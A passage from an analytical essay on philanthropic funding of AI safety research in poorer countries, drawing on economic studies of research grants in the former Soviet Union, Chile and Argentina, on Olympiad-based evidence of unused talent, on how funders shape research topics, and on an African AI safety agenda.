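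A few hundred dollars for computing could decide whether a student in Lagos can run an experiment, while a researcher in San Francisco would probably have an employer to pay for it. BlueDot would be well placed to find out how often its grants make this difference, but it publishes no breakdown of its totals by country. Outsiders can be sure only that countries BlueDot cannot pay have received nothing. They cannot tell whether Africa has received 20 of the 1,359 Rapid Grants or 200.

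### Comparisons nobody has made

None of these programmes has published results for similar people who did not take part. Cape Town could use the roughly 990 applicants it turned down as a comparison group. If six of the ten fellows have safety jobs in two years' time, that count alone will not show how many of those jobs the fellowship produced. If five of the ten best rejected applicants also have safety jobs, the fellowship produced about one extra job for $205,000. If only one of them does, it produced about five, at $41,000 each.

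With groups this small, a difference of one or two jobs could be luck, so the organisers would need to combine results from several years. Economists have run controlled studies of grants in other fields. A programme with far more good applicants than places could run one too, by drawing lots among applicants near the cut-off.

The people who report the results are often also raising money, which gives them a reason to mention participants who joined well-known laboratories and leave out those who returned to their old work. A donor could reduce this problem by paying someone else to contact every participant after one, two and five years, including those who no longer answer the organisers' emails. For a group of 24, each round might take a few days.

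Short follow-up can also make a programme look worse than it was. A student who attended a camp in 2024 may still be finishing a degree, and a group she founded could introduce dozens of others to the subject after she leaves. Condor has closed, so no one is now responsible for checking whether the groups at Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch still meet, although it would be easy to find out.

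## What studies of grants and talent in poorer countries show

Economists have found that in the former Soviet Union, Chile and Argentina, where scientists had few other sources of money, those who got research grants published more than similar scientists who did not. No AI safety programme in Africa, Latin America or India has published such a comparison, so evidence from other sciences is the best guide to what a small grant there might do. Most of the scientists in these studies already had years of research experience, so the results are weaker evidence about beginners.

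### Five hundred dollars after the Soviet collapse

In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had over a quarter of the world's scientists and engineers. Three years later the Soviet state collapsed, and public money for science almost disappeared. Some scientists went unpaid for a time, and others earned as little as $7 a month. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million to support them, and the following year his International Science Foundation gave more than 26,000 researchers $500 each, about a year's salary.

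The foundation wanted to pay within four months, so it used a simple rule. Any applicant with three papers in approved journals since 1988 could have the money if they signed a statement that they would spend most of 1993 on their research. They also had to have earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and worked abroad for no more than three months. Nobody checked how they spent the grant.

Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used the rule to measure the grant's effect by comparing scientists who barely qualified with those who narrowly missed, a method economists call regression discontinuity. For example, two physicists might each have published two papers in 1992, while one had also published a paper in 1988 and the other in 1987. Only the physicist with the 1988 paper qualified, although the two had nearly identical records. If many such pairs diverge after 1993, the grant is the likely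 reason. Comparing all recipients with everyone else would be misleading, because people with three recent papers tend to be more productive anyway.

Many eligible scientists never applied, so only 26 per cent of the 543 scientists just above the cut-off in Ganguli's records received the grant. So did 11 per cent of the 386 just below it, because of errors in matching names and papers. From 1994 to 1997, those above the cut-off published an average of 1.97 papers each and those below it 1.65, a difference of 0.32. Being above the cut-off raised the chance of having a grant by only 14.8 percentage points, so dividing 0.32 by 0.148 gives about 2.2 extra papers per recipient.

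Ganguli's full estimates use 2,602 scientists and allow for trends and the length of each career. In the table below, an effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be luck:

| Outcome | Scientists just below the cut-off | Effect of receiving $500 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | 0.3 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | 1.4 |
| Published anything, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points | 11 points |
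| Published anything, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | 17 points |

The grant more than doubled publications, at a cost of roughly $100 per extra paper. Citations per paper also rose in the first few years, so recipients were not just publishing more papers of lower quality. The grant also seems to have kept people in science, though Ganguli counted anyone who published nothing in a period as having left, and some of those people may have stayed at their institutes.

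Outside Moscow, the grant raised the chance of still publishing in 1998–2002 by an estimated 62 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. In Moscow it had no detectable effect. Ganguli attributes this to Moscow's better-paid jobs outside science, larger number of foreign funders and higher cost of living, which made $500 less likely to determine whether someone stayed in science.

The main weakness is the division by 0.148, the measured difference in the share of scientists who received grants, because it magnifies both small gaps and errors. The share still publishing in 1998–2002 was 55 per cent above the line and 50 per cent below it, and the method turns that gap into 41 points. If the name-matching missed many recipients and the true difference in grants was 30 points, the effect on each recipient would be half as large. Ganguli's more cautious estimate compares eligible with ineligible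 scientists, regardless of who received the money. The eligible scientists published about 20 per cent more a year, although even this result is only borderline statistically significant.

Ganguli also repeated the analysis at a false cut-off, where scientists on both sides had enough papers to qualify. Publications did not jump there, which makes it less likely that the method itself produced the result. The figures above are from the 2011 version of the study. In the journal version, Ganguli (2017) again concluded that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cut-off and had lasting effects.

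### National research funds in Chile and Argentina

Chile and Argentina had no comparable collapse, and their grants were much larger. Chile's national research fund, FONDECYT, has held competitions since 1982, and in the 1990s it gave about $50,000 per project. Reviewers rank the proposals, and the fund normally supports those above a cut-off. In *The Impact of National Research Funds*, Benavente, Crespi and colleagues (2012) compared researchers just above and just below the cut-off. They studied 3,143 lead researchers who applied between 1988 and 1997, of whom 886 won grants.

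Over the next six years, a grant added about two papers in internationally indexed journals, a large gain given that the average unsuccessful applicant published 3.1. The fund sometimes made exceptions to its own ranking, and when Benavente and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate rose to between three and six papers but became much less precise. However, an earlier evaluation of the same fund, *The Impact of National Research Funds* (2007), found no significant effect for projects submitted between 1988 and 1995.

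The choice of sample may have affected the result. Benavente and colleagues left out people who were rejected at first and won later. These people were probably among the better unsuccessful applicants, so leaving them out makes the grants look more effective. The study also left out winners who won again within six years, which probably makes the grants look less effective. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

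They found no improvement in quality, measured by citations per paper, and suggest two reasons. FONDECYT's grants were less than a third of the usual size in many rich countries, which may have been enough to produce more papers but not to pay for better equipment or new data. The fund also wouldn't close a project until researchers showed that they had submitted a paper to an indexed journal, which gave them good reason to choose safe projects.

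A difference in who had published could also explain this result. Only people with at least one indexed paper can have an average number of citations, and 52 per cent of the funded researchers had such a paper, compared with 36 per cent of the others. A grant that helped someone publish a first paper that few people cited would lower the funded group's average without making anyone's work worse. The simplest estimate makes a gain of more than about one citation per paper unlikely, when the average was about seven, but the estimate that corrects for the fund's exceptions is too imprecise to rule out much.

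Argentina's fund, FONCYT, had approved more projects than it could pay for, so some researchers passed the quality review but got no money. *Money for Science?* (Chudnovsky, López and colleagues, 2008) uses them as a comparison group. It matches funded and unfunded researchers with similar characteristics and compares how much each group's output changed. For example, if funded researchers went from three papers to five while similar unfunded ones went from three to four, the estimated effect of the grant would be one extra paper.

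Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the grants raised both the number of papers researchers published and the standing of the journals they published in, especially for young researchers. Benavente and colleagues estimated the gain in Argentina at about one extra publication. The method controls for permanent differences between people, such as ability, but its estimates would be biased if the fund had chosen researchers whose careers were already advancing quickly.

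Quality appears to have risen in Argentina but not in Chile, though the two studies measured it differently. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent articles, and an article in a well-known journal may still attract no readers. Benavente and colleagues think the larger Argentine grants explain the different results. That is plausible, but two countries are too few to separate the effect of grant size from the effects of the countries' other differences.

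The Argentine grants also helped researchers find collaborators. *The Impact of Funding on Research Collaboration* (Ubfal and Maffioli, 2010) used the same kind of comparison group and found that funded researchers gained more co-authors, and more contacts through those co-authors. Most of the effect came from a minority who built very large networks. The programme helped pay for conference trips, which may partly explain the gains. For an AI safety researcher far from San Francisco or London, a travel budget could be as useful as the same amount spent on computing.

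At $50,000 for two extra papers, each extra paper in Chile cost about $25,000, around 250 times the Soviet figure of $100. Inflation explains very little of the difference. The Soviet state had already paid for the scientists' training and laboratories, and $500 covered a year of their time because wages had collapsed. Grants to researchers in Nairobi are therefore unlikely to produce papers for $100 each.

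### Equal scores, unequal careers

People who favour grants to poorer countries often argue that talent there goes unused. If ability is spread more evenly around the world than money is, donors should be able to find very talented people whom nobody else is supporting. Testing this requires a measure of ability that is comparable across countries. Research records do not provide one, because they reflect the support people have received.

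In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six contestants, who all attempt the same six problems, worth 42 points in total. Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people whose last contest was between 1981 and 2000, recording their doctorates in mathematics and their mathematical papers and citations up to 2015.

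The scores predicted later research quite well. With each extra point, the chance of a doctorate in mathematics rose by about one percentage point and publications rose by 2.6 per cent. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from ten leading departments.

But among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to get a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to get one from a leading department. Agarwal and Gaule report that these contestants also produced 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations. The gap in papers was 19 per cent for lower-middle-income countries and 8 per cent for upper-middle-income ones.

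These percentages slightly exaggerate the gaps because they are differences in logarithms. A difference of −0.337 is a fall of about 29 per cent, and if the 56 per cent comes from the same conversion, the actual fall is about 43 per cent. Both figures describe the number of papers or citations plus one, because many contestants had none and zero has no logarithm. The gaps are still large. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that if contestants from all the poorer countries had been as productive in mathematics as those from rich countries, all contestants together would have published about 10 per cent more papers and received 17 per cent more citations.

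Some of this may not be wasted talent. Contestants from poorer countries may train harder for the Olympiad because a medal can get them into a good university. If so, the same score would indicate less ability or less interest in mathematics. But rich countries usually have better training camps, which would bias the comparison the other way. Some contestants may also prefer work outside mathematics. A Vietnamese medallist who became an excellent AI engineer would count as a loss in this study because she published no mathematics.

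Agarwal and Gaule checked for this by searching online for the 2,272 medallists. Those from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were less likely to work in academic mathematics, and the two found no sign that more of them had moved to other academic subjects or to visible jobs in industry. Such searches will miss some people, particularly in countries where fewer employers list their staff. Still, the result suggests that most of the gap is not due to medallists choosing another science.

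A good deal of talent is probably lost before the contest, and a research grant at 25 comes too late for someone who never had a good mathematics teacher. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but had 48 per cent of the contestants. When Agarwal and Gaule wrote, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each with over 20 million people, had never taken part.

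The weakest part of the argument is the step from showing that talent goes unused to concluding that grants would help. Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why the gap exists, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A fellowship would help someone who cannot afford graduate school. It would do less for someone whose university has nobody able to supervise them, and very little for someone who prefers a career in banking. Agarwal and Gaule suggest fellowships, recruitment by leading universities and stronger departments in poorer countries, but they did not test any of these.

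Based on this study, funders that want to find overlooked people could give more weight to standard tests of skill, such as a set research task that they mark without seeing applicants' names. An Olympiad score means the same thing wherever the contestant lives, while a reference from a well-known supervisor is available mainly to people who have already worked in a hub.

### When scientists emigrate

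Agarwal and Gaule classified people by the country they represented at the Olympiad, regardless of where they lived later. The gap therefore includes people who emigrated and does not measure what a researcher loses by staying at home.

Moving also brings scientists more attention from their peers. In a separate study, Ganguli found that citations to Russian scientists' Soviet-era papers rose after the scientists moved to the United States, compared with citations to similar papers by scientists who had not emigrated. The papers had not changed, so the increase probably reflects better contacts rather than better work, although some scientists may have moved because Americans were already becoming interested in them.

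This makes citations a doubtful way to compare researchers in different countries. It may partly explain why Agarwal and Gaule found a larger gap in citations than in papers, and why Indian AI safety papers are less likely than American ones to be among the most cited. It also means a good safety result from Bengaluru may need some promotion before anyone at a leading laboratory reads it.

In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran found little evidence that the arrival of Soviet scientists made scientists already in the United States more productive. Agarwal and Gaule point out that newcomers can displace others when the number of university posts is limited. Displacement may be less likely in AI safety at present, because philanthropic funding is growing quickly and should create new posts.

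Grants can also affect whether scientists emigrate. Ganguli estimated that the $500 grant cut emigration by 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who were still publishing. That seems too large to take literally, because across the whole sample only about 10 per cent of the scientists just below the cut-off emigrated. The grant had no clear effect on emigration outside Moscow.

Soros's foundation also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to share among their research teams. Ganguli matched the recipients with similar scientists who narrowly missed the grant. The recipients published 8 per cent more, and their emigration rate was 5.7 percentage points higher. Ganguli thinks they emigrated more because staying productive kept them attractive to foreign employers. A donor who wants to build expertise in Kenya should therefore expect some of the most successful grantees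 to leave. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the donor cares more about Kenya or about AI safety research as a whole.

### What would have to be true for AI safety

The Soviet and Latin American results apply best to people who can already do research. The scientists near Ganguli's cut-off had published their first papers around 1976, about 17 years before the grant. The Chilean applicants were 43 on average, and even the young researchers in Argentina had submitted proposals good enough to pass a national review. A lecturer in computer security in Kampala who wants to study attacks on language models is in a similar position. The studies provide very little evidence about whether a grant to a student who has just finished an online course would lead to useful work.

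Equipment also has to be cheap or already available. Five hundred dollars could not refit a Soviet laboratory, and many recipients said they had spent it on living costs, so the extra papers must have come mostly from researchers having more time. Much AI safety work meets this condition, including legal and policy research and tests of existing models that need only a few hundred dollars of computing. Training a large model from scratch does not, and a grant for such work would probably produce much less if it covered the researcher's rent but not processors.

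The third condition is that recipients have little other income or funding for the work. This was true of most Soviet scientists, but less so in Moscow, where the grant did not measurably keep people in science. A software engineer in Bengaluru with several job offers is in a similar position to the Moscow scientists. A few thousand dollars might pay for a project between jobs, but it is unlikely to change her career. The same sum could matter far more to a university lecturer who teaches extra classes to pay the rent. A funder should therefore ask what each applicant would do without the grant, because the funder cannot tell this from the average income in the applicant's country.

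Grants can raise research output even where there has been no national economic collapse. Chile had nothing like the Soviet crisis in the 1990s, and its grants still raised output, probably because FONDECYT was almost the only national source of money for basic research. AI safety researchers in most poorer countries are in a similar position, since their governments rarely have a programme for the subject. A simple selection method also seems to be enough in some cases. Soros's foundation chose people by counting their papers and got good results, though this works only where applicants have had the chance to publish.

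Some differences are harder to overcome. Soviet scientists worked in established fields with colleagues, journals and agreed standards, whereas someone working alone on AI safety may have nobody nearby to tell her that a question is already answered or an experiment is flawed. The studies also measured papers and citations, while a donor worried about AI wants research that makes systems safer. Chile's experience suggests that funders who require a publication will get publications, so an AI safety programme should be careful about what it asks grantees to deliver.

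Funders could find out fairly cheaply whether these results apply to AI safety. The 58 applicants whom grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but who got no money are comparable to the unfunded researchers in Argentina, but they are too few for a firm answer. Suppose 20 per cent of unfunded applicants are still working on AI safety after two years, and a grant raises this to 30 per cent. Even if the funder chose between equally good applicants at random, it would need about 290 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. BlueDot Impact makes enough Rapid Grants to run such a study on its own, but smaller programmes would have to combine their results.

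## How funders influence which problems are studied

Funders influence research mostly by choosing whom to pay and train, because persuading established scientists to change subjects is expensive. In AI safety, donors' beliefs seem to matter more than their location. Donors in California and Berlin who worry about catastrophe support similar work, while American donors with other concerns fund very different work. But most of the recent growth in safety papers comes from researchers with no known link to the specialist funders.

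### From a budget to a research question

Funders usually start to influence which problems are studied through the wording of their calls for applications. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, covers only catastrophic risks from AI, and Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions on other topics. An application from a lecturer in Nairobi who wants to start an organisation that tests medical chatbots in Kiswahili would probably be filtered out.

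Calls for proposals can make the most difference to subjects that few people study. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, which deals with what can go wrong when AI systems interact. No award could exceed $1 million, so the full sum would pay for at least ten projects. Since 2019, three leading machine-learning conferences have accepted only 45 papers on the subject, compared with 657 on interpretability, where the same money would make much less difference.

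Some funders choose the solution as well as the problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting security inspections between leading AI companies. The GTR fund in Berlin says it funds people rather than set projects, but it also lists the subjects it cares about.

Applicants adapt their proposals to what funders want. A researcher interested in how chatbots answer medical questions in Hausa might present the project as a test of whether safety training carries over to other languages. The funder has no real influence if only the title changes, but it does if a reviewer asks her to measure dangerous advice instead of accuracy, because that changes the experiment.

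Training probably has a longer effect, because newcomers learn their mentors' methods. Someone who spends their first paid year on interpretability will probably look for an interpretability job afterwards. MATS, the mentoring programme for safety researchers, was the main organisation behind 48 safety papers at the three conferences, more than any other organisation.

Funders can also change a field through their choice of which grants to renew, even if no researcher changes subject. Suppose 50 researchers work on interpretability and 50 on protecting people from AI-assisted fraud. Each year a funder renews 80 per cent of the interpretability grants and 60 per cent of the fraud grants, and researchers who lose their grants leave the field. After three years, about 26 interpretability researchers and 11 fraud researchers remain, and interpretability's share has risen from 50 to about 70 per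 cent.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated how hard it is to get medical researchers to switch topics. He studied calls for proposals in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

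Myers also looked at which scientists applied, and inferred how much money would make a change of direction worthwhile for them. To change the content of their work by about 30 per cent, they would need to expect roughly $4 million, more than any of the agency's common grants provides. Scientists were much more likely to respond to calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*. However, the journal version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), concludes that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

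Those scientists had spent years training in a speciality, and many had laboratories to run. A student with a laptop gives up much less by changing subject, so a $3,000 grant might decide which of two problems she tries first. A grant of that size will not turn a professor of computer vision into a specialist on deceptive AI. Myers notes that major science agencies spend almost nothing on helping scientists switch subjects. BlueDot Impact's career transition grants are meant for that purpose.

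### What safety researchers publish

A classification from 2026 shows which safety topics reach the main machine-learning conferences. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model read every title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes. Fairness and ordinary reliability had classes of their own, so the safety class is fairly close to the narrow sense of the term. It contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total, which the model then divided among 17 topics:

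| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist deliberately misleading inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 9% |
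| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise work they cannot easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics | | 267 | 11% |

The topics with the fewest papers are AI welfare, with two, and biological risk, with three. Five papers cover model organisms, which are models that researchers give a dangerous trait in order to study it. Nine cover control, the attempt to keep an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm.

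These low numbers do not necessarily mean that funders ignore the topics. Counts of conference papers, like counts of journal articles, leave out much company and informal research, and policy specialists have little reason to submit papers to a machine-learning conference. The boundaries between topics are also uncertain, because a paper on why models give false answers could count as either safety or reliability.

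The same project searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten, and the Future of Life Institute in eight. About 600 papers have a confirmed link to some organisation on the list, so Open Philanthropy helped fund roughly one in five of those and one in 20 of all the safety papers.

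Only ten papers thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, which is surprisingly few given that it made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, according to Manifund. Some grantees may have forgotten to thank it, and many were doing other work, such as organising courses. Papers at these conferences are therefore a poor measure of what small grants produce.

The growth of the field suggests that the specialist funders' influence is limited. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one. Of the 945 additional papers, 800 (about 85 per cent) had no identified link. The search probably missed around a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the result.

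Someone still paid most of these authors, usually perhaps a university, a science agency or a company outside the field. They may also have taken up topics that the specialist funders made popular. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest topic in 2023, and if groups with specialist money moved into it first, that would suggest they influenced the rest. But chatbots were also becoming very popular at the time, which gave every computer scientist a reason to ask how they work. The classification's data are public, so anyone could compare when the two groups of authors took up each topic. (BlueDot Impact supported the project with Rapid Grants, so it is also an example of small grants paying for something other researchers can use.)

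The growth helps researchers in poorer countries mainly if their own universities or governments pay for research. A lecturer in São Paulo may be able to choose a safety topic without asking any American foundation, but a lecturer in Kampala whose university has no research budget still has to find an outside donor interested in her question.

### Changing the evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been trying out a way to get different judgements from one pool of money. In 2024 it added two groups of evaluators to its main one, chosen for their strong support of either freedom or fairness. Its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from the powerful, and a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life. The fund reasons that a panel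 looking for consensus may neglect both values, because each tends to be championed by either the political right or the left.

All eligible applications go to all three groups. The totals for 2026 come from Manifund, and those for 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund:

| Evaluators | Expected, 2026 | Recommended, 2026 | Share | Recommended, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | $2M to $4M | $31.2M | 49% | $14.0M | 41% |
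| Main | $10M to $20M | $13.5M | 21% | $15.0M | 44% |
| Fairness | $2M to $4M | $8.0M | 13% | $1.8M | 5% |
| Computed average of all evaluators | | $10.4M | 16% | $3.6M | 10% |

The Freedom group could recommend a total of about eight times the top of its expected range because the groups have no fixed budgets. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do if given to each applicant, and each donor rates how much they value following each evaluator's advice. Software then combines these estimates and ratings. The large Freedom total shows that the donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, gave a lot of weight to those evaluators. Changing the evaluators left the final decision with the donors.

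The groups chose differently. In 2025, leaving aside the computed average, 33 of the 88 grants had support from only one group: 19 from Freedom, 11 from Main and three from Fairness. Only the Fairness group supported the AI & Democracy Foundation, a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University and a collaboration with a research centre in Berkeley, with $506,000 in total. Only the Main group supported SecureBio's general work on biological threats, with $754,000.

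Evaluators have less reason to support a project that others are already funding, so a zero does not always mean they disliked it. Conflicts of interest also affect recommendations. The Freedom group recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Main group only $46,000, but two of the Main evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run that institute and presumably could not vote for it.

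The labels are also imprecise. Applications that said they were about freedom received $11.8 million from all evaluators combined, so at least $2.2 million of the Freedom group's $14.0 million went to other applications.

Only one grant gives any indication of what this could mean for poorer countries. The ILINA Program in Nairobi received 4.4 per cent of the Fairness group's money in 2025, 1.4 per cent of the Main group's and nothing from the Freedom group. However, the Fairness group had so little money that it contributed less than the Main group.

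Several evaluators have served more than once, which limits the variety of opinion. In both 2024 and 2025, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz were Freedom evaluators and Irene Solaiman was a Fairness evaluator, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the following year's list. Mowshowitz now also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. The other two Fairness evaluators in 2025 were Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who favour the broad sense of AI safety.

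In 2026 the organisers also stopped some grants that evaluators wanted to make. Manifund reports that Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, acknowledged that this had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". It asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants.

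In a better-controlled experiment, each group of evaluators would have the same budget and review the same applications, without seeing the other groups' choices until the end. Any difference in the grants would then come from the evaluators' judgement or from luck.

### Where donors live and what they believe

A donor in San Francisco may fund research on uncontrollable AI because people there talk about it, or because of a belief the donor would hold anywhere. One way to distinguish the influence of location from that of belief is to compare donors who hold the same belief in different places, and donors in the same country who hold different beliefs.

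The GTR fund in Berlin supports work on loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, the concentration of power and international agreements. These priorities are similar to Coefficient Giving's. Macroscopic, in Switzerland, concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, which reflects its founders' interests more than its location.

American donors differ much more from one another. Schmidt Sciences supports safety research, but most of its AI money goes to useful applications and to making AI more capable. The Gates Foundation starts from the belief that AI can improve lives. One of its competitions, Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence Use, gave awards to nearly fifty researchers from 17 countries in Africa, Asia and South America, according to Grand Challenges. The OpenAI Foundation's public services programme for cities has a similar purpose.

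Donors who know poorer countries well mostly pay people there to build AI applications. A computer scientist in Kampala may find it easier to get money for a clinic's chatbot than for a study of whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice. These donors could fix part of this problem by setting aside, say, a tenth of each grant for independent safety tests. The tests would be AI safety work in the broad sense, and funding them this way would need no new foundation or grant competition.

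These comparisons suggest that donors' beliefs explain their choice of problems better than their location does, but the comparisons cover only a handful of donors. Beliefs also depend partly on location, because people pick up ideas from friends and colleagues. The most useful comparison would be with donors in poorer countries, but the main philanthropic funders are all in rich ones. So nobody knows whether a Kenyan or Brazilian donor worried about catastrophe would choose different problems.

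### Diseases and crop pests

In medicine, where needs and research are easier to count, researchers' location clearly matters to what they study. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared the number of articles on 111 conditions with the years of healthy life lost to each. For every 10 million years lost to a disease within a country, researchers there published about 74 per cent more articles on it, though the margin of error was wide. Worldwide, the burden of a disease explained almost none of the research on it.

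Most researchers work in rich countries, so the local pattern produces a global imbalance. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) found that high-income countries had 16 per cent of the world's people and 10 per cent of its disease burden, but produced nearly 80 per cent of the papers. Diseases that most affect rich countries, such as colon cancer and Alzheimer's, had ten times as many papers for each healthy year lost as diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria.

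The poorest countries have very few researchers, who mostly study their own countries' diseases. They devote 36 per cent of their papers to the group of diseases that includes malaria, but produce only 6 per cent of the world's research on it. Rich countries devote 3 per cent of their papers to the same group and produce 58 per cent of the research. A small change in what rich countries study would therefore produce more papers on these diseases than a large change in what the poorest countries study.

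The pattern is different in the richer half of middle-income countries, which includes China and Brazil. There, the diseases that mainly affect rich countries cause 19 per cent of the disease burden but get 30 per cent of the papers. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues suggest that citations may be one reason, because researchers in middle-income countries are cited more when they study rich countries' diseases. They call this speculative, and they found no similar bias in which papers leading journals accept. Still, a grant to Bengaluru may not produce research on Indian problems, because an ambitious researcher there may prefer the same questions as her competitors in Berkeley. A donor who wants her to work on something else would have to say so in the call for proposals.

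Farming shows what can happen when countries import technology developed for conditions elsewhere. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2025) used data on new plant varieties, patents, harvests, and the locations of crop pests and diseases, and found that inventors concentrate on conditions in the countries that lead in farm technology. A maize variety that resists an insect common in Iowa may not help a Kenyan farmer whose crop has a different pest. Countries whose pests differ more from the leaders' adopt less of the new technology and produce less. Using an economic model, Moscona and Sastry estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20 per cent of the differences in farm productivity between countries.

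The comparison fits some kinds of AI safety research better than others. A filter that engineers tuned to catch harmful requests in English resembles the Iowa maize, because it may miss the same requests in Tamil. Interpretability is more like basic chemistry, because a method for finding deception inside a model should work wherever the model is used. AI safety researchers also have no agreed measure, equivalent to healthy years lost, for the harm that AI might do. Health researchers can show that malaria gets too little attention relative to its burden, but nobody can do the same calculation for loss of control over AI.

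### Ahmed and colleagues' criticism

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that donors helped build a community whose members keep confirming one another's beliefs. They describe four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a university group, read about extinction risk, get career advice from people who share the concern, and take a job at an AI company, where her work adds to the research that persuades later students.

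Funding helped the AI safety community grow quickly. Ahmed and colleagues point to Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which in 2022 gave grants to many of the community's organisations, researchers and media projects. They argue that the community's ideas then reached newspapers and governments within about a year, and that people need to understand the community to judge its claims. Another group, often called the AI ethics community, prioritises harms that AI already causes and had no donor that large.

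The criticism is persuasive about how ideas spread, but it does not show that the ideas are wrong. Cancer researchers also have charities, conferences and prizes, and they recruit students who already care about cancer. It matters more whether people inside the community change their minds when the evidence goes against them, and whether outsiders check their work. AI safety has been weak on outside checking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, avoiding some of the problems of universities but perhaps also losing some of their strengths.

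Defenders of the donors reply that catastrophic risks are global and that hardly anyone else would pay to study them. If an AI system escaped control or helped someone release a deadly virus, people in Lagos would be in danger as well as people in San Francisco, so both would benefit from good research wherever it was done. They are right that the subject is neglected, since only nine of the 2,701 papers at the three conferences in 2019 were about safety in this sense.

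This argument defends the donors' early decisions better than their current ones. Safety papers made up 8.3 per cent of those accepted at these conferences in 2026, and most had no identified link to specialist donors. The subject as a whole is therefore no longer neglected there, although some problems within it are still far more neglected than others. Addressing a global risk can also require local knowledge, for example if an attacker writes to a model in Hausa because its filters work badly in that language.

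In 2023, Open Philanthropy held a contest with prize money for arguments that might change its views on when very powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that it received 135 entries. The foundation had expected most of them to come from people who already shared its basic outlook, and worried that its staff might not recognise a good argument in an unfamiliar style. A similar contest today could have some judges from outside the field and advertise at universities in Nairobi, São Paulo and Delhi.

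## What AI safety means in different places

Agendas from Africa, India and Latin America mostly use "AI safety" in the broad sense, which includes election disinformation, job losses and chatbots that misunderstand patients. Donors worried about catastrophe would pay for only part of that work. But views do not closely follow geography, since some researchers in Nairobi and Cape Town work on catastrophic risks, and some critics of the narrow sense work in Edinburgh and Pittsburgh. Both sides have reason to want AI systems that behave safely in every language, and recent tests show that many do not.

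### An African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is a white paper by 25 researchers and practitioners, most of them at African institutions. It sorts risks into three groups taken from that year's International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole.

Their examples are mostly African. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories. In Ghana, a youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments about a presidential election until OpenAI closed its accounts. The malfunction they worry about is that models trained mainly on American and European data will be unreliable elsewhere. The third group of risks includes chatbots replacing call-centre workers and discarded electronics piling up at the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra.

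One heading mentions "loss of control", but the examples under it are about people, such as extremists who might hijack military AI and mercenaries who use it without oversight. In writing about catastrophic risk, the phrase usually refers to an AI system that nobody can stop or correct.

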